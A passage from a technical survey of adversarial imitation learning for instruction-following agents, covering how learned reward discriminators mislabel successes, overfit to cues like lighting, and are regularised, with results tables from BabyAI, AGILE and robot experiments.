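Xu and Denil note that the share of successes should rise as the policy improves, but they hold the assumed share, $\eta$, fixed throughout training. If the agent's successes are distributed like the expert's, a success scores $\eta$ divided by the true share. When the agent succeeds 90% of the time, a success scores 0.56 with $\eta = 0.5$ and 0.28 with $\eta = 0.25$. If $\eta$ is too high, as it will be early in training, the formula subtracts more than the successes contributed, and the loss rewards the discriminator for accepting failures.

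Xu and Denil tested different values of $\eta$ on one task, lifting an object. A low $\eta$ made the discriminator classify nearly everything as failure, and a high one made it classify everything as success. At 0.5, it classified both successes and failures correctly, and the policy did best.

Xu and Denil tuned $\eta$ separately for each task and used 0.25 for a walking robot, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking blocks. If $\eta$ measures the agent's success, one would expect walking to need the highest value, because the walking agents came close to the expert while the stacking agents fell short of the best possible performance. Xu and Denil suggest a schedule or a running estimate of $\eta$ as future work. Until someone builds one, $\eta$ seems to be partly a setting for how lenient the discriminator should be, and tuning it requires the same outside measure of success as tuning AGILE's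 $\rho$.

### Results on lifting and stacking

The discriminators in these experiments took camera images as input, while the policies received the simulator's exact state, so that differences between runs would come mainly from the reward. The expert, an agent trained on the true reward, supplied 50 trajectories each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking.

All the methods came close to the expert on the walking task. On lifting, where a simulated arm had to pick up a banana-shaped object, GAIL without regularisation overfitted from the start and learned nothing useful. A heavily regularised GAIL baseline did learn, but the non-negative method learned faster and ended up near the expert. On stacking a red cube on a blue one, the baseline's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps, and the non-negative method did much better.

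On the lifting task, Xu and Denil also set aside some expert demonstrations that the discriminator never trained on. As the policy improved, GAIL's discriminator still classified its training demonstrations as successes but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted every demonstration in both sets throughout training, which ties the overfitting to the labels. The share of the agent's own attempts that it classified as successes rose during training and ended close to $\eta$. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the objective itself pushes that share towards $\eta$.

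Each of these tasks has a single goal and no instruction. With instructions, the share of successes would differ from one instruction to the next. AGILE's agent, for example, did far better with four blocks than with eight, so no single $\eta$ fits both. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the same non-negative estimator to agents with many goals, though it specifies each goal as a state to reach rather than a sentence.

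### Measuring the damage with an oracle

Żołna and colleagues isolated the false negatives from everything else that happens as a policy improves, which neither AGILE's curves nor the lifting results do. They worked in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it and follows instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". They began with GAIL, using a discriminator that takes the instruction and the whole trajectory as input and rewards the agent once, at the end of the attempt.

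Oracle filtering is a diagnostic that uses the programmed reward to find the agent's successful attempts and remove them from the discriminator's negative examples. The policy never receives the programmed reward, so any improvement must come from cleaner labels.

They tried three sizes of demonstration set. The largest had as many demonstrations as behavioural cloning needed to pass 99% success, which was 250,000 for PutNextLocal, the level with the ball and the key. The others were 8 and 64 times smaller. The table shows success rates with the smallest set, about 3,900 demonstrations for PutNextLocal. GoToLocal asks the agent to go to a named object, and PickupLoc asks it to pick up an object described by its position, such as "a box in front of you".

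| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| Plain GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Fake conditioning with Done Detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Plain GAIL was no better than cloning at this dataset size, and it failed to reach 99% success on any of the three levels even with the full set. With the false negatives removed, it nearly solved two of them using 64 times fewer demonstrations. This is the clearest evidence that false negatives are a major cause of GAIL's trouble with instructions. Oracle filtering also raised success from 78.5% to 99.7% on a level where the instruction is always "go to the red ball", so the effect isn't specific to instructions.

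Żołna and colleagues write that oracle filtering solves every level with an eighth of the demonstrations, but their figures for PutNextLocal are 93.1% with an eighth and 97.4% with the full set, both below their 99% criterion. So false negatives were not the only problem on that level. Another possible problem is that a good agent produces few failures, which gives the discriminator little variety to learn from. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps a language model's old responses as negatives so that past failures stay in training.

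Oracle filtering cannot serve as a remedy, because anyone who has the programmed reward could train the policy on it directly. The opposite filter makes sense in some settings. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains language models with a program that checks whether an answer is correct and a discriminator that compares the answer with human writing. The discriminator receives only the model's *correct* answers as negatives. Since the program already checks correctness, the discriminator only has to detect the remaining differences from human answers.

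### Pairing attempts with the wrong instruction

Żołna and colleagues' own remedy, fake conditioning, needs no programmed reward. It replaces a rollout's instruction with a different one, drawn at random, before the rollout goes to the discriminator as a negative. For example, an attempt that put the green ball next to the red key might be labelled a failed attempt at "put the blue ball next to the yellow box". The negative label is almost certainly right, even if the attempt succeeded at its original instruction. The policy always acts on the original instruction.

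In the worked example, the 60% of steps that the agent spends in goal states would no longer lower those states' scores, because those steps would appear only under other instructions. A goal state's score would instead fall the more often the agent reached it while following a different instruction. If that happened in 0.1% of steps, the score would be $0.01/0.011 \approx 0.91$.

Some swapped labels are still wrong. In AGILE's grid, a red circle above a blue square also satisfies "put a red block above a square", "put a blue square below a circle" and 15 other instructions. Those are 17 of the remaining 989 instructions, so a random swap would produce a false negative nearly 2% of the time. This is much lower than the 60% in the example, but the rate is higher if most of the instructions overlap.

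A more serious weakness of fake conditioning is that the discriminator may be able to detect a swapped instruction from the opening scene. If the instruction mentions a yellow box and the room doesn't contain one, the pair must be a negative, whatever the agent does next. The discriminator could then learn to classify pairs by whether the objects are present, regardless of what the agent does with them. AGILE's grid would be especially prone to this because an episode contains only the blocks named in its instruction and one more, so most swapped instructions would name a block that isn't there.

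The Done Detector, a second discriminator, addresses this. Its positives are complete expert trajectories and its negatives are the same trajectories cut short, all with their original instructions. Both contain the same objects, so it has to learn whether the task is finished. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards. None of the Done Detector's data come from the agent, so it has no false negatives and doesn't change as the policy improves. But it needs whole demonstrations, and AGILE's expert supplies only finished states.

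On PutNextLocal with the smallest set, fake conditioning alone reached 91.4%, and adding the Done Detector raised this to 98.2%. Oracle filtering reached only 66.7% even though its labels are perfect, so clean labels can't account for the whole gain. The rest probably comes from the swapped instructions, which, like LangGoalIRL's relabelled trajectories, train the discriminator to use the words of the instruction.

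### Exploits and returning false negatives

With fake conditioning, the discriminator no longer trains on the agent's attempts under the instructions that produced them, so its rewards for those attempts may be inaccurate, and the agent can exploit the inaccuracies. Żołna and colleagues tested a version that swaps the instructions on the expert's trajectories instead of the agent's. It uses no agent data, which makes this problem worse and means the training is no longer adversarial. On PutNextLocal it reached 97.9% with an eighth of the demonstrations but only 53.1% with the full set. Adding the Done Detector raised the full-set result to 99.6%.

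Żołna and colleagues also tried a third discriminator, which compares the agent's trajectories with the expert's and receives no instruction. It was meant to keep the agent's behaviour close to what the other discriminators had trained on, but it brought back false negatives because the agent's successes were again labelled as failures. Adding it to fake conditioning lowered success on PutNextLocal from 91.4% to 59.4% with the smallest set of demonstrations, but made almost no difference with the full set. They suspect that false negatives were the main reason it did worse than the Done Detector. The difference between the two set sizes would be consistent with a discriminator memorising a small number of demonstrations more easily.

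Fake conditioning swaps one instruction for another, so it needs more than one. For the level where the target is always the red ball, Żołna and colleagues trained an agent on GoToLocal, where the red ball is one of many targets. This agent found the red ball 98.9% of the time with the smallest set, almost as often as the agent trained with oracle filtering.

### Harder mismatches

Random swaps are often too easy, even for much larger models. *CriticHack* (2026) tested Robometer, a reward model that scores videos of robots, on 3,584 recorded attempts at opening a particular drawer. Replacing the instruction with "pick up the cup" dropped every score to nearly zero. Naming the wrong drawer instead raised the scores of attempts that had opened the right one. The score under the right instruction minus the score under the wrong one should be higher for successes, but it ranked a successful attempt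 above a wrong-drawer attempt only 19% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Robometer had learned the kind of task but not which object the instruction meant. *CriticHack* concludes that a reward model needs training data with the same action on a different object, a mismatch that random swapping may rarely produce.

CounterAlign, by Kondoh and colleagues, creates mismatched examples by swapping either the instruction or the movement and keeping the other. It measures how similar two instructions are by the robot's behaviour rather than their wording. An instruction counts as similar if some moment in its demonstrations resembles the current one in both the camera image and the robot's movement. CounterAlign swaps in an instruction only if its similarity falls in a middle range, because a less similar one would make the mismatch too obvious and a more similar one might also fit the movement,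 which would make the label a false negative. It uses a similar range when swapping movements.

A further set of examples replaces both the instruction and the movement. Some of these pairs will match by chance, so Kondoh and colleagues treat them as unlabelled and apply the same non-negative estimator as Xu and Denil. Their method thus combines the two remedies, using labelled negatives where a mismatch is fairly certain and unlabelled data where it isn't.

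Their ablations give only modest support for the combination. On the simulated tests that changed the task, averaged over the four groups of tasks, behavioural cloning succeeded 24.8% of the time and adversarial training without mismatches 31.3%. Adding mismatched examples gave 31.8%, adding a regulariser for the discriminator gave 35.8%, and adding the unlabelled pairs gave 40.5%. But on tests that moved the objects, adding the unlabelled pairs lowered success from 41.0% to 37.5%. Each average covers 400 trials, so gaps of four or five points could easily be due to chance. The method's discriminators and critics also raise the number of trainable parameters from 3.4 billion to 12.7 billion, and training needs at least five high-end GPUs, compared with one for cloning.

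In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) use methods similar to fake conditioning and the Done Detector, but without adversarial training. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so they made failure examples from the successes. Language models wrote alternative instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be paired with "clean the pot on the stove". The researchers also cut successful videos short. Another model checked each example and rejected doubtful ones, so successes are less likely to be labelled as failures than with randomly swapped instructions. This process is too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so they ran it once to create training data for a reward model that predicts progress from 1 to 5.

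On their benchmark, a version with 4 billion parameters was off by 0.845 points on average. The error was 1.075 without the shortened videos and 1.450 without either kind of manufactured failure. Much of that gain may come from how they built the benchmark, since the same process produced most of its failures, although people checked them. On the part of the benchmark with naturally occurring robot failures, the three errors were nearly identical, between 0.797 and 0.813.

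The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, trained a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in its training data. Success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, compared with 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards. Because this reward model never trains on the policy's attempts, the policy's successes can't be mislabelled as failures in its training data, but the policy can still exploit it, as with any frozen reward.

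## Discriminator overfitting and how it is limited

A discriminator can withhold reward from good attempts even when all of its labels are right. Suppose a person photographs finished block arrangements in daylight, and the robot's camera records its attempts under a lamp. The discriminator can then classify every image correctly by brightness, without learning anything about blocks. Xu and Denil give lighting as an example and consider the problem worst for high-dimensional observations, such as camera images. The discriminator can also tell the two sets apart by memorising examples or recognising the expert's personal habits. Cues like brightness are available from the first rollout, whereas false negatives build up as the agent succeeds.

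### How a shortcut empties the reward

Suppose the discriminator's log-odds are the sum of a task term and a brightness term. The task term is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The brightness term is −5 for all of the agent's images and +5 for all of the expert's.

| Agent's attempt | Log-odds | AGILE's reward | GAIL's reward | AIRL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no brightness cue | 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 1 |
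| Failure, no brightness cue | −1 | 0 | 0.31 | −1 |
| Success, with the cue | −4 | 0 | 0.018 | −4 |
| Failure, with the cue | −6 | 0 | 0.002 | −6 |

The cue eliminates AGILE's reward and shrinks the gap between success and failure under GAIL's rule from 1 to 0.016. AIRL's rule keeps the full gap, but every reward becomes strongly negative, which encourages the agent to end episodes early where it can.

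The table is optimistic because it assumes that the discriminator learned the task term. Using brightness alone, the discriminator already gives every image a 99.3% probability of its correct label. Its loss is 0.007 per image, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so further training hardly changes the network.

If every attempt earns the same reward $k$, the policy has nothing to learn from. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) traces this to a property of the policy gradient, the quantity that reinforcement learning follows:

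$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] = k\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s) = k\,\nabla 1 = 0 .$$

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so with equal rewards the pushes towards different actions cancel out.

Cues that the agent can copy, unlike the lighting in a robot's scene, cause a different problem. If the expert always finished with the cursor in the left-hand column, the agent can learn to do the same. The cue then no longer separates agent from expert, and the discriminator comes to rely on another. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how a policy guided by such features can settle in states that don't amount to meaningful behaviour.

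### Finding out what the discriminator has learned

Low scores for every attempt look the same whatever caused them, so diagnosing the problem takes separate tests.

To check for overfitting to the scene, one can score observations that contain no task information, such as the opening frames of expert and agent episodes. If the discriminator distinguishes the expert frames from the agent frames, it is using the lighting, the rendering or the camera position. AGILE's expert data contain no opening frames, so its users would have to collect some.

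Overfitting to the expert set can be detected by scoring expert examples held back from training. If the training examples score 0.95 and the held-out ones 0.4, the discriminator has memorised its data. GAIL's discriminator failed this test in Xu and Denil's lifting experiment. For an instruction-conditioned discriminator, it would be worth holding out whole instructions and whole buildings too, because a new photograph of a building already paired with the same instruction in training is an easy test.

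A discriminator that ignores the instruction can pass both tests. Shuffling the instructions among the expert examples can reveal this, because the scores should drop sharply if the discriminator uses the instruction. If they only fall from 0.9 to 0.85, the discriminator is mostly rewarding expert-looking scenes. The swapped instructions should include near misses, such as the same action on a different drawer, since *CriticHack* found a reward model that passed the easy swaps but failed on near misses. The reverse test keeps the instruction and swaps the behaviour. It would detect the shortcut in LangGoalIRL, where generated instructions received high rewards whatever the agent did.

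The expert's habits are harder to find because nobody knows in advance which ones to look for. One approach is to vary a single feature and watch the score. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, did this with GAIL on a simulated tabletop game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. They changed only the distance between peg and ball in recorded expert moments. The log-odds fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned that the expert stays close to the ball.

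The log-odds covered a range of only 0.00 to 0.09. Under GAIL's rule, that gives a reward of 0.69 far from the ball and 0.74 next to it, and the agent ended up drifting passively towards the centre of the board. Sohm and colleagues do not blame the narrow range alone, because the discriminator could also have used speed to tell the expert from the agent. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent's hit their limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. Giving both the same limit would have removed this cue.

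### Limiting how sharply the score can change

To memorise individual examples, a network needs a score that jumps between inputs that are nearly the same. Several remedies restrict such jumps.

AGILE does so by clipping weights. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs, multiplied by a list of weights $w$. After every update, training replaces the list with

$$w \cdot \min\big(1,\; 1/\lVert w\rVert\big) ,$$

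where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 1.2 and 1.6 have a norm of 2 and become 0.6 and 0.8, while a list with a norm below 1 stays as it is. In AGILE's discriminator, the last unit turns 100 hidden numbers into the log-odds. With its norm held at 1, two inputs whose hidden numbers lie a distance of 2 apart can differ by at most 2 in log-odds, for example scoring 0.27 and 0.73. Bahdanau and colleagues found this clipping crucial, but they give no success rate for training without it.

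Spectral normalisation is stricter than AGILE's rule, under which a layer of 100 units with identical weights of norm 1 could still stretch a difference between inputs tenfold. It divides a layer's whole weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch any input. Evidence for it is mixed. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports in an appendix that it seemed to make training more stable, but cautions there that some of its choices had no rigorous statistical test.

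A gradient penalty acts on the score itself. A common form adds to the discriminator's loss

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert - 1)^2\big] ,$$

where $f$ is the network's output before it becomes a probability and $\nabla_x f$ measures how fast that output changes with the input. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Smoothing the discriminator can hurt when the task itself has sharp boundaries. *DecompGAIL* (2025) tested gradient penalties on simulated traffic. The penalties modestly improved a plain discriminator, mainly by making its scores vary less, but interactions between other vehicles still distorted those scores even when they were irrelevant to the driver. Adding the penalties to a better discriminator, designed to ignore those interactions, made the traffic less realistic overall because they blurred the sharp distinction between colliding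 and not colliding.

Instructions often create sharp boundaries between right and wrong outcomes. For example, moving a red circle by one cell can decide whether it is above the blue square. A clipped reward model can still learn such boundaries, as AGILE's was almost always right. Its images help, because moving a block by one cell changes many pixels. The wording may be harder to handle, because changing a single word can reverse the correct answer.

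### Softer labels and dropout

LangGoalIRL uses label smoothing, which trains the discriminator towards 0.95 for expert examples and 0.05 for the agent's, instead of 1 and 0. The ideal score becomes

$$D^* = \frac{0.95\,p_{\text{expert}} + 0.05\,p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{expert}} + p_{\text{policy}}} .$$

Smoothing barely changes the score of a state that makes up 30% of the expert's data and 10% of the policy's, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.725. Its effect is large at the extremes, where pushing the log-odds beyond ±2.94 raises the loss. Without smoothing, the discriminator can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain about examples it already classifies correctly.

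Smoothing doesn't remove a shortcut. If the discriminator can separate the data by brightness, every attempt scores 0.05 instead of almost 0, and the reward is just as flat. Zhou and Small also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step, so the discriminator can't rely on any one unit to memorise an example. Their ablations vary how the goal generator is used but not the smoothing or the dropout, so the contribution of either is unknown.

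### Limiting what the discriminator can use

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit the amount of information that reaches the classifier. An encoder turns each input $x$ into a bell-shaped distribution over codes $z$, and the classifier receives only a random draw from it. The training objective is

$$\min_{D,E}\,\max_{\beta\ge 0}\;\; L_D + \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(E(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I))\big] - I_c\Big) .$$

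$L_D$ is the usual discriminator loss, computed on the codes. The KL term measures how far the distribution of an input's code is from a fixed distribution shared by all inputs. If the two were identical, the code would reveal nothing about the input. The limit $I_c$ caps the average of this term over inputs. To enforce the cap, training raises the weight $\beta$ when the average is above $I_c$ and lowers it when the average is below.

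Separating two equally common classes perfectly takes one bit of information per example, so any limit below one bit prevents it. With a limit of half a bit, even the best classifier gets at least 11% of examples wrong. Code that uses natural logarithms measures the KL term in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats, so a limit of 0.9 nats would not prevent perfect separation. The policy's reward is GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$, with $D$ computed at the mean of the distribution to avoid adding noise.

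Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs is a simpler way to make the two sources overlap, but the right amount is hard to choose and changes during training. Peng and colleagues' method adjusts it automatically. In their experiments, which involved no instructions, a simulated humanoid learned acrobatic skills from motion recordings, with results comparable to those from hand-engineered rewards, and simulated characters learned from raw video to perform skills such as running.

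The bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator can use, but it doesn't select the information relevant to the task. If brightness best distinguishes expert from agent, the code will probably keep brightness. The code could lose colour or word order first, since the discriminator may need them only to separate a nearly correct attempt from a correct one.

Image augmentation randomly changes the brightness, tint or framing of both the expert's and the agent's images, so that those properties no longer predict the source. The designer has to know which changes are harmless, and fewer are harmless when the agent follows instructions. Shifting the colours would make an image no longer match "put a red circle above a blue square", and mirroring an image turns "left of" into "right of". Sohm and colleagues could mirror their game recordings along both axes, which quadrupled the data,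 because the board is symmetric and the goal never changes. An instruction-following system would have to rewrite the instruction along with the image.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) addresses cues that are hard to randomise. It uses expert and agent observations that contain purposeless behaviour and differ only in irrelevant features. Whenever the discriminator separates the two sets better than chance, an extra term in its objective pushes its accuracy back down, which discourages it from using whatever cue it had found. In effect, this makes the opening-frame test part of training. The method could work with instructions if both sets contain the same instructions in the same proportions. Otherwise the discriminator could separate them by their wording.

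### Update ratios and replayed experience

Another option is to train the discriminator less, so that it never gets far ahead of the policy. In AGILE, one of the sixteen workers updates the discriminator and the other fifteen update the policy. If they all run at the same speed, the policy gets about fifteen updates for each discriminator update, though the discriminator's batches are much larger.

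AGILE's discriminator had ample opportunity to memorise the expert pairs. If the 500 million training steps count all sixteen workers, the discriminator made about two million updates with 128 expert pairs each, so it trained on each of the dataset's 130,000 pairs roughly 2,000 times.

Sohm and colleagues instead froze their discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's moves exceeded 75%. Training looked healthy, with a loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55–60%. But guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so a discriminator that had learned very little could produce the same figures. A discriminator that fully used the speed cue would have been right almost every time, so the freeze and the other stabilisers probably kept it from learning that cue and most of the useful ones. Restraining the discriminator can therefore produce the same flat reward as letting it overfit.

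*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes several discriminator steps per policy update when training language models. It argues that a single step leaves the discriminator under-trained, and that the policy can exploit the noisy reward that results. Its system also limits the size of each reward and draws training examples from stores of past positives and negatives.

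Replaying old attempts gives the discriminator more varied negatives, which makes it less likely to fixate on some quirk of the latest policy. Replay doesn't help stop the discriminator from memorising expert examples in AGILE, whose expert set never grows. Hindsight relabelling in LangGoalIRL adds new positives throughout training, which may partly explain why it helped so much.

A discriminator's noise can be measured directly. *NEAR* describes an experiment that stopped training the policy but kept training the discriminator. Since the policy's behaviour no longer changed, any swings in its reward came from the discriminator. The test works just as well with instructions, and could show whether the reward has settled for each instruction.

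### The comparison by Orsini and colleagues

Most of these remedies come from papers that tested one idea on a few tasks. Orsini and colleagues implemented in a single program more than 50 choices about the discriminator's design, training and regularisation, and about the policy's training. They trained half a million agents with different combinations of these choices, using demonstrations from both trained agents and people.

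Regularisers that limit how fast the score can change improved performance, but dropout and weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, often worked equally well. Neither of these two was designed for adversarial training, which suggests that the discriminator's problem is largely ordinary overfitting, which any reasonable regulariser reduces.

Results from artificial demonstrations poorly predicted results from human ones, so an algorithm tuned only on recordings of a trained agent may do badly with human demonstrations. The results probably differ because people hesitate and solve the same task in several ways, which gives the discriminator more habits it can use to recognize demonstrations.

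This matters for both main instruction-following systems, because programs generated AGILE's goal states and the routes in Room-to-Room. People wrote the Room-to-Room directions, so LangGoalIRL's data had human variety in language but not in movement.

Chirra and colleagues tested several of these regularisers again in 2025 on three simplified arcade games, using the settings Orsini and colleagues recommended. The table gives average scores over 16 runs, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. The last column uses the reward rule their language-model search found. The entropy bonus rewards the discriminator for less certain predictions.

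| Regulariser | Asterix, GAIL's rule | Breakout, GAIL's rule | Space Invaders, GAIL's rule | All three, GAIL's rule | All three, discovered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

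With GAIL's reward rule, no regulariser beat plain training on average, but this was because of the results on Asterix. The entropy bonus and the gradient penalty clearly helped on the other two games. Spectral normalisation had by far the lowest average under GAIL's rule but didn't change the average under the discovered rule. The best regulariser therefore depends on both the task and the reward rule, and settings recommended for robots can't be assumed to work for games. All the demonstrations came from a trained agent, so the study provides no evidence about the gap between artificial and human data.

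Regularisation has firmer support from theory. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analysed an algorithm that penalises both large rewards and large changes to the policy. With $K$ practice episodes and $N$ expert trajectories, the gap to the expert is at most proportional to $1/K + 1/N$. Increasing both $K$ and $N$ tenfold cuts this bound tenfold, compared with about threefold at the more usual square-root rate. However, this gap includes the penalties, so it is not quite the gap in task performance.

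### What carries over to instructions

Of the methods above, only AGILE's clipping and replay, LangGoalIRL's smoothing, dropout and replay, and the language-model system's stabilisers come from training with instructions or prompts. No published experiment measures the separate effect of any of these. The closest result is the gain from CounterAlign's discriminator regulariser, which is small enough to be due to chance. Everything else in this section comes from agents trained on a single task.

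Memorisation is probably a bigger danger with free-form instructions than in those experiments. Xu and Denil had between 50 and 200 demonstrations of each task, and AGILE had about 130 goal states per instruction. LangGoalIRL's discriminator had 14,025 human instructions with one route each. The instructions average 29 words, so nearly all are unique, and the discriminator could identify an expert example from its wording and the first photograph. Held-out instructions are therefore essential for judging any remedy.

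The diagnostic tests and label smoothing carry over to instruction-conditioned discriminators with little change, since label smoothing applies equally to every input. It is riskier to limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change or how much information it can use, because a limit strong enough to stop memorisation may also prevent it from distinguishing "red" from "blue". One can use the shuffled-instruction test to set these limits without a programmed reward, strengthening the regulariser until held-out expert examples score about as well as the training ones and weakening it if near-miss instructions start to score well too.

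## Whether the reward depends only on the final state

Even a well-regularised discriminator can score an attempt only on the information in its input. For example, a photograph of a robot by a bed doesn't show the route the robot took to get there. The systems covered so far differ in how much of an attempt their reward depends on.

| Kind of reward | Depends on the instruction and | Arrives | Example |
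|---|---|---|---|
| State reward | the current state | at every step | AGILE |
| Transition reward | the current state and the action | at every step | LangGoalIRL |
| Trajectory reward | everything the agent observed and did | once, at the end | GAIL as adapted by Żołna and colleagues |
| Final-state reward | the last state | once, at the end | navigators rewarded only for where they stop |

AGILE's policy collects reward at every step, not only at the final state, even though Bahdanau and colleagues trained the discriminator on goal states and evaluated the agent on its last state.

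### Four instructions

The instruction "Put a red circle above a blue square" works with all four kinds of reward, because one image of the grid is enough to tell whether the agent has followed it.

"Pick up the box in front of you" refers to the agent's starting position. Suppose one box is ahead of the agent at the start and another is behind it. Whichever one it picks up, the agent ends up holding a box, and the final state doesn't include where it started. Making the reward depend on the action as well doesn't help, because a BabyAI agent has to face an object to pick it up, so either box would be in front of it at that moment. Distinguishing the two boxes requires a reward that depends on the trajectory.

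The same instruction can need a different kind of reward depending on what its author meant. If "Put the ball next to the key" means that the agent should move the ball, judging success requires knowing which object moved, because the two also end up side by side when the agent carries the key to the ball. A transition reward could catch this mistake when the agent puts the key down, provided the state shows what it is carrying. AGILE's grid avoids the problem by definition, since a red circle above a blue square counts whichever block the agent moved. The agent needed to be free to choose which block to move when Bahdanau and colleagues made the red squares immovable.

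"Walk past the fireplace and wait by the bed" constrains the route, but a final-state reward is the same whether or not the agent passes the fireplace. A state reward that gives $f$ for passing the fireplace and $b$ for waiting by the bed can't reward only attempts that do both, because $f + b$ would have to be 1 while $f$ and $b$ were each 0. A large enough $f$ can still make the correct route the best one, but an agent that goes straight to the bed also gets some reward, and one that circles the fireplace may get $f$ repeatedly.

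This assumes that the state contains no memory. If the state includes a record of the past, a reward on single states or transitions can also depend on the route. LangGoalIRL's state includes an LSTM's summary of earlier views. But Zhou and Small trained that LSTM only by behavioural cloning, so it may keep only what helps to choose the next move. For example, it may not record that the agent passed the fireplace, because that no longer affects the next move.

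### A discriminator with memory

Żołna and colleagues give the discriminator memory. At each step, it combines the instruction with the agent's view, adds the action, and passes the result to an LSTM. After the last step, it gives one score $D(c,\tau)$ for the whole trajectory $\tau$, and the agent receives a reward of $-\log(1-D(c,\tau))$.

Memory is useful here for two reasons. First, the agent sees only the cells in front of it, so if it puts the ball next to the key and then turns round, its last observation may show an empty floor. A camera over the room would fix this. Second, the box instruction is about the past, so judging it would require memory even with the camera.

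The discriminator trains only on complete trajectories, so its scores for unfinished ones are unreliable. The agent therefore gets a single reward at the end, which also avoids the reward bias that comes with rewards at every step.

The obvious alternative is to train on partial trajectories too, labelling the expert's as positive and the agent's as negative. Żołna and colleagues compared the two using plain GAIL and their full demonstration sets:

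| Discriminator trained on | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trajectories only | 98.7% | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| Complete and partial trajectories | 93.6% | 95.3% | 85.0% |

They suspect that the expert's short partial trajectories are hard to distinguish from the agent's failures. Three steps towards the green ball look the same whether or not the walker later finds the key. Imbalance could also matter, because a 20-step demonstration has 19 unfinished beginnings and one complete version. If training sampled them evenly, 95% of the discriminator's positive examples would show an unfinished task. The Done Detector instead labels the expert's unfinished trajectories as negatives.

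Success also fell on GoToLocal, where the agent only has to reach a named object, so the drop isn't specific to instructions about the past. The comparison is only indirect evidence against rewarding the agent at every step, because it varied the discriminator's training data.

The timing of the judgement mattered much more. BabyAI normally ends an episode when a programmed check finds the task complete, but an agent with a learned reward has no such check. Żołna and colleagues gave the agent a Done action that ends the episode, and added it to the end of every demonstration. Without Done termination, the success rate of their best method, trained on an eighth of the demonstrations, fell from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal, from 99.2% to 47.3% on PickupLoc and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal.

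The paper's explanation is that ending attempts early yields more episodes from the same number of steps. Another reason may be that, without the action that ends an attempt, a successful attempt continues until the step limit, and the discriminator has to score a long stretch of aimless behavior that probably has no counterpart in the demonstrations. The agent might also move the ball away again. Either way, the drop doesn't measure the value of memory, since the discriminator had memory in both runs.

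A discriminator that scores whole trajectories has fewer training examples than one that scores single steps. Fu, Luo and Levine tried scoring trajectories before settling on single steps, and the discriminator overfitted easily. They had 50 demonstrations per task, which gives a trajectory discriminator 50 positive examples, while a step discriminator gets one from every recorded step. Żołna and colleagues had thousands of demonstrations even in their smallest datasets.

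### Why a reward on states alone can transfer

Trajectory rewards can express more instructions, but there is a good argument for keeping actions and history out of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all environment dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state). Rewards that depend on actions can easily fail to meet this condition.

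Suppose an agent in a hallway turns left into a bedroom or right into a kitchen, spends one step there, and the episode ends. The true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the bedroom. A reward learned by AIRL may include shaping terms $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, because they leave the best policy unchanged. Let $h$ be 2 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Turning right then gives a reward of $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$, and the step in the kitchen gives $1 - 2 = -1$. The discounted total is 0.99 for turning right and 0 for turning left, the same as under the true reward.

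If the rooms are swapped and the learned reward is a function of state and action, turning right still earns 1.98, although it now leads to the bedroom. Turning left earns 0 and then −0.99 in the kitchen, so the agent goes to the bedroom. A reward of 1 for being in the kitchen would have worked in both houses.

Fu, Luo and Levine proved that a learned reward is disentangled, and equals the true reward up to a constant, if both rewards depend only on the state, the learned reward produces the optimal policy in the training environment, and the dynamics are what they call decomposable. Conversely, they proved that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

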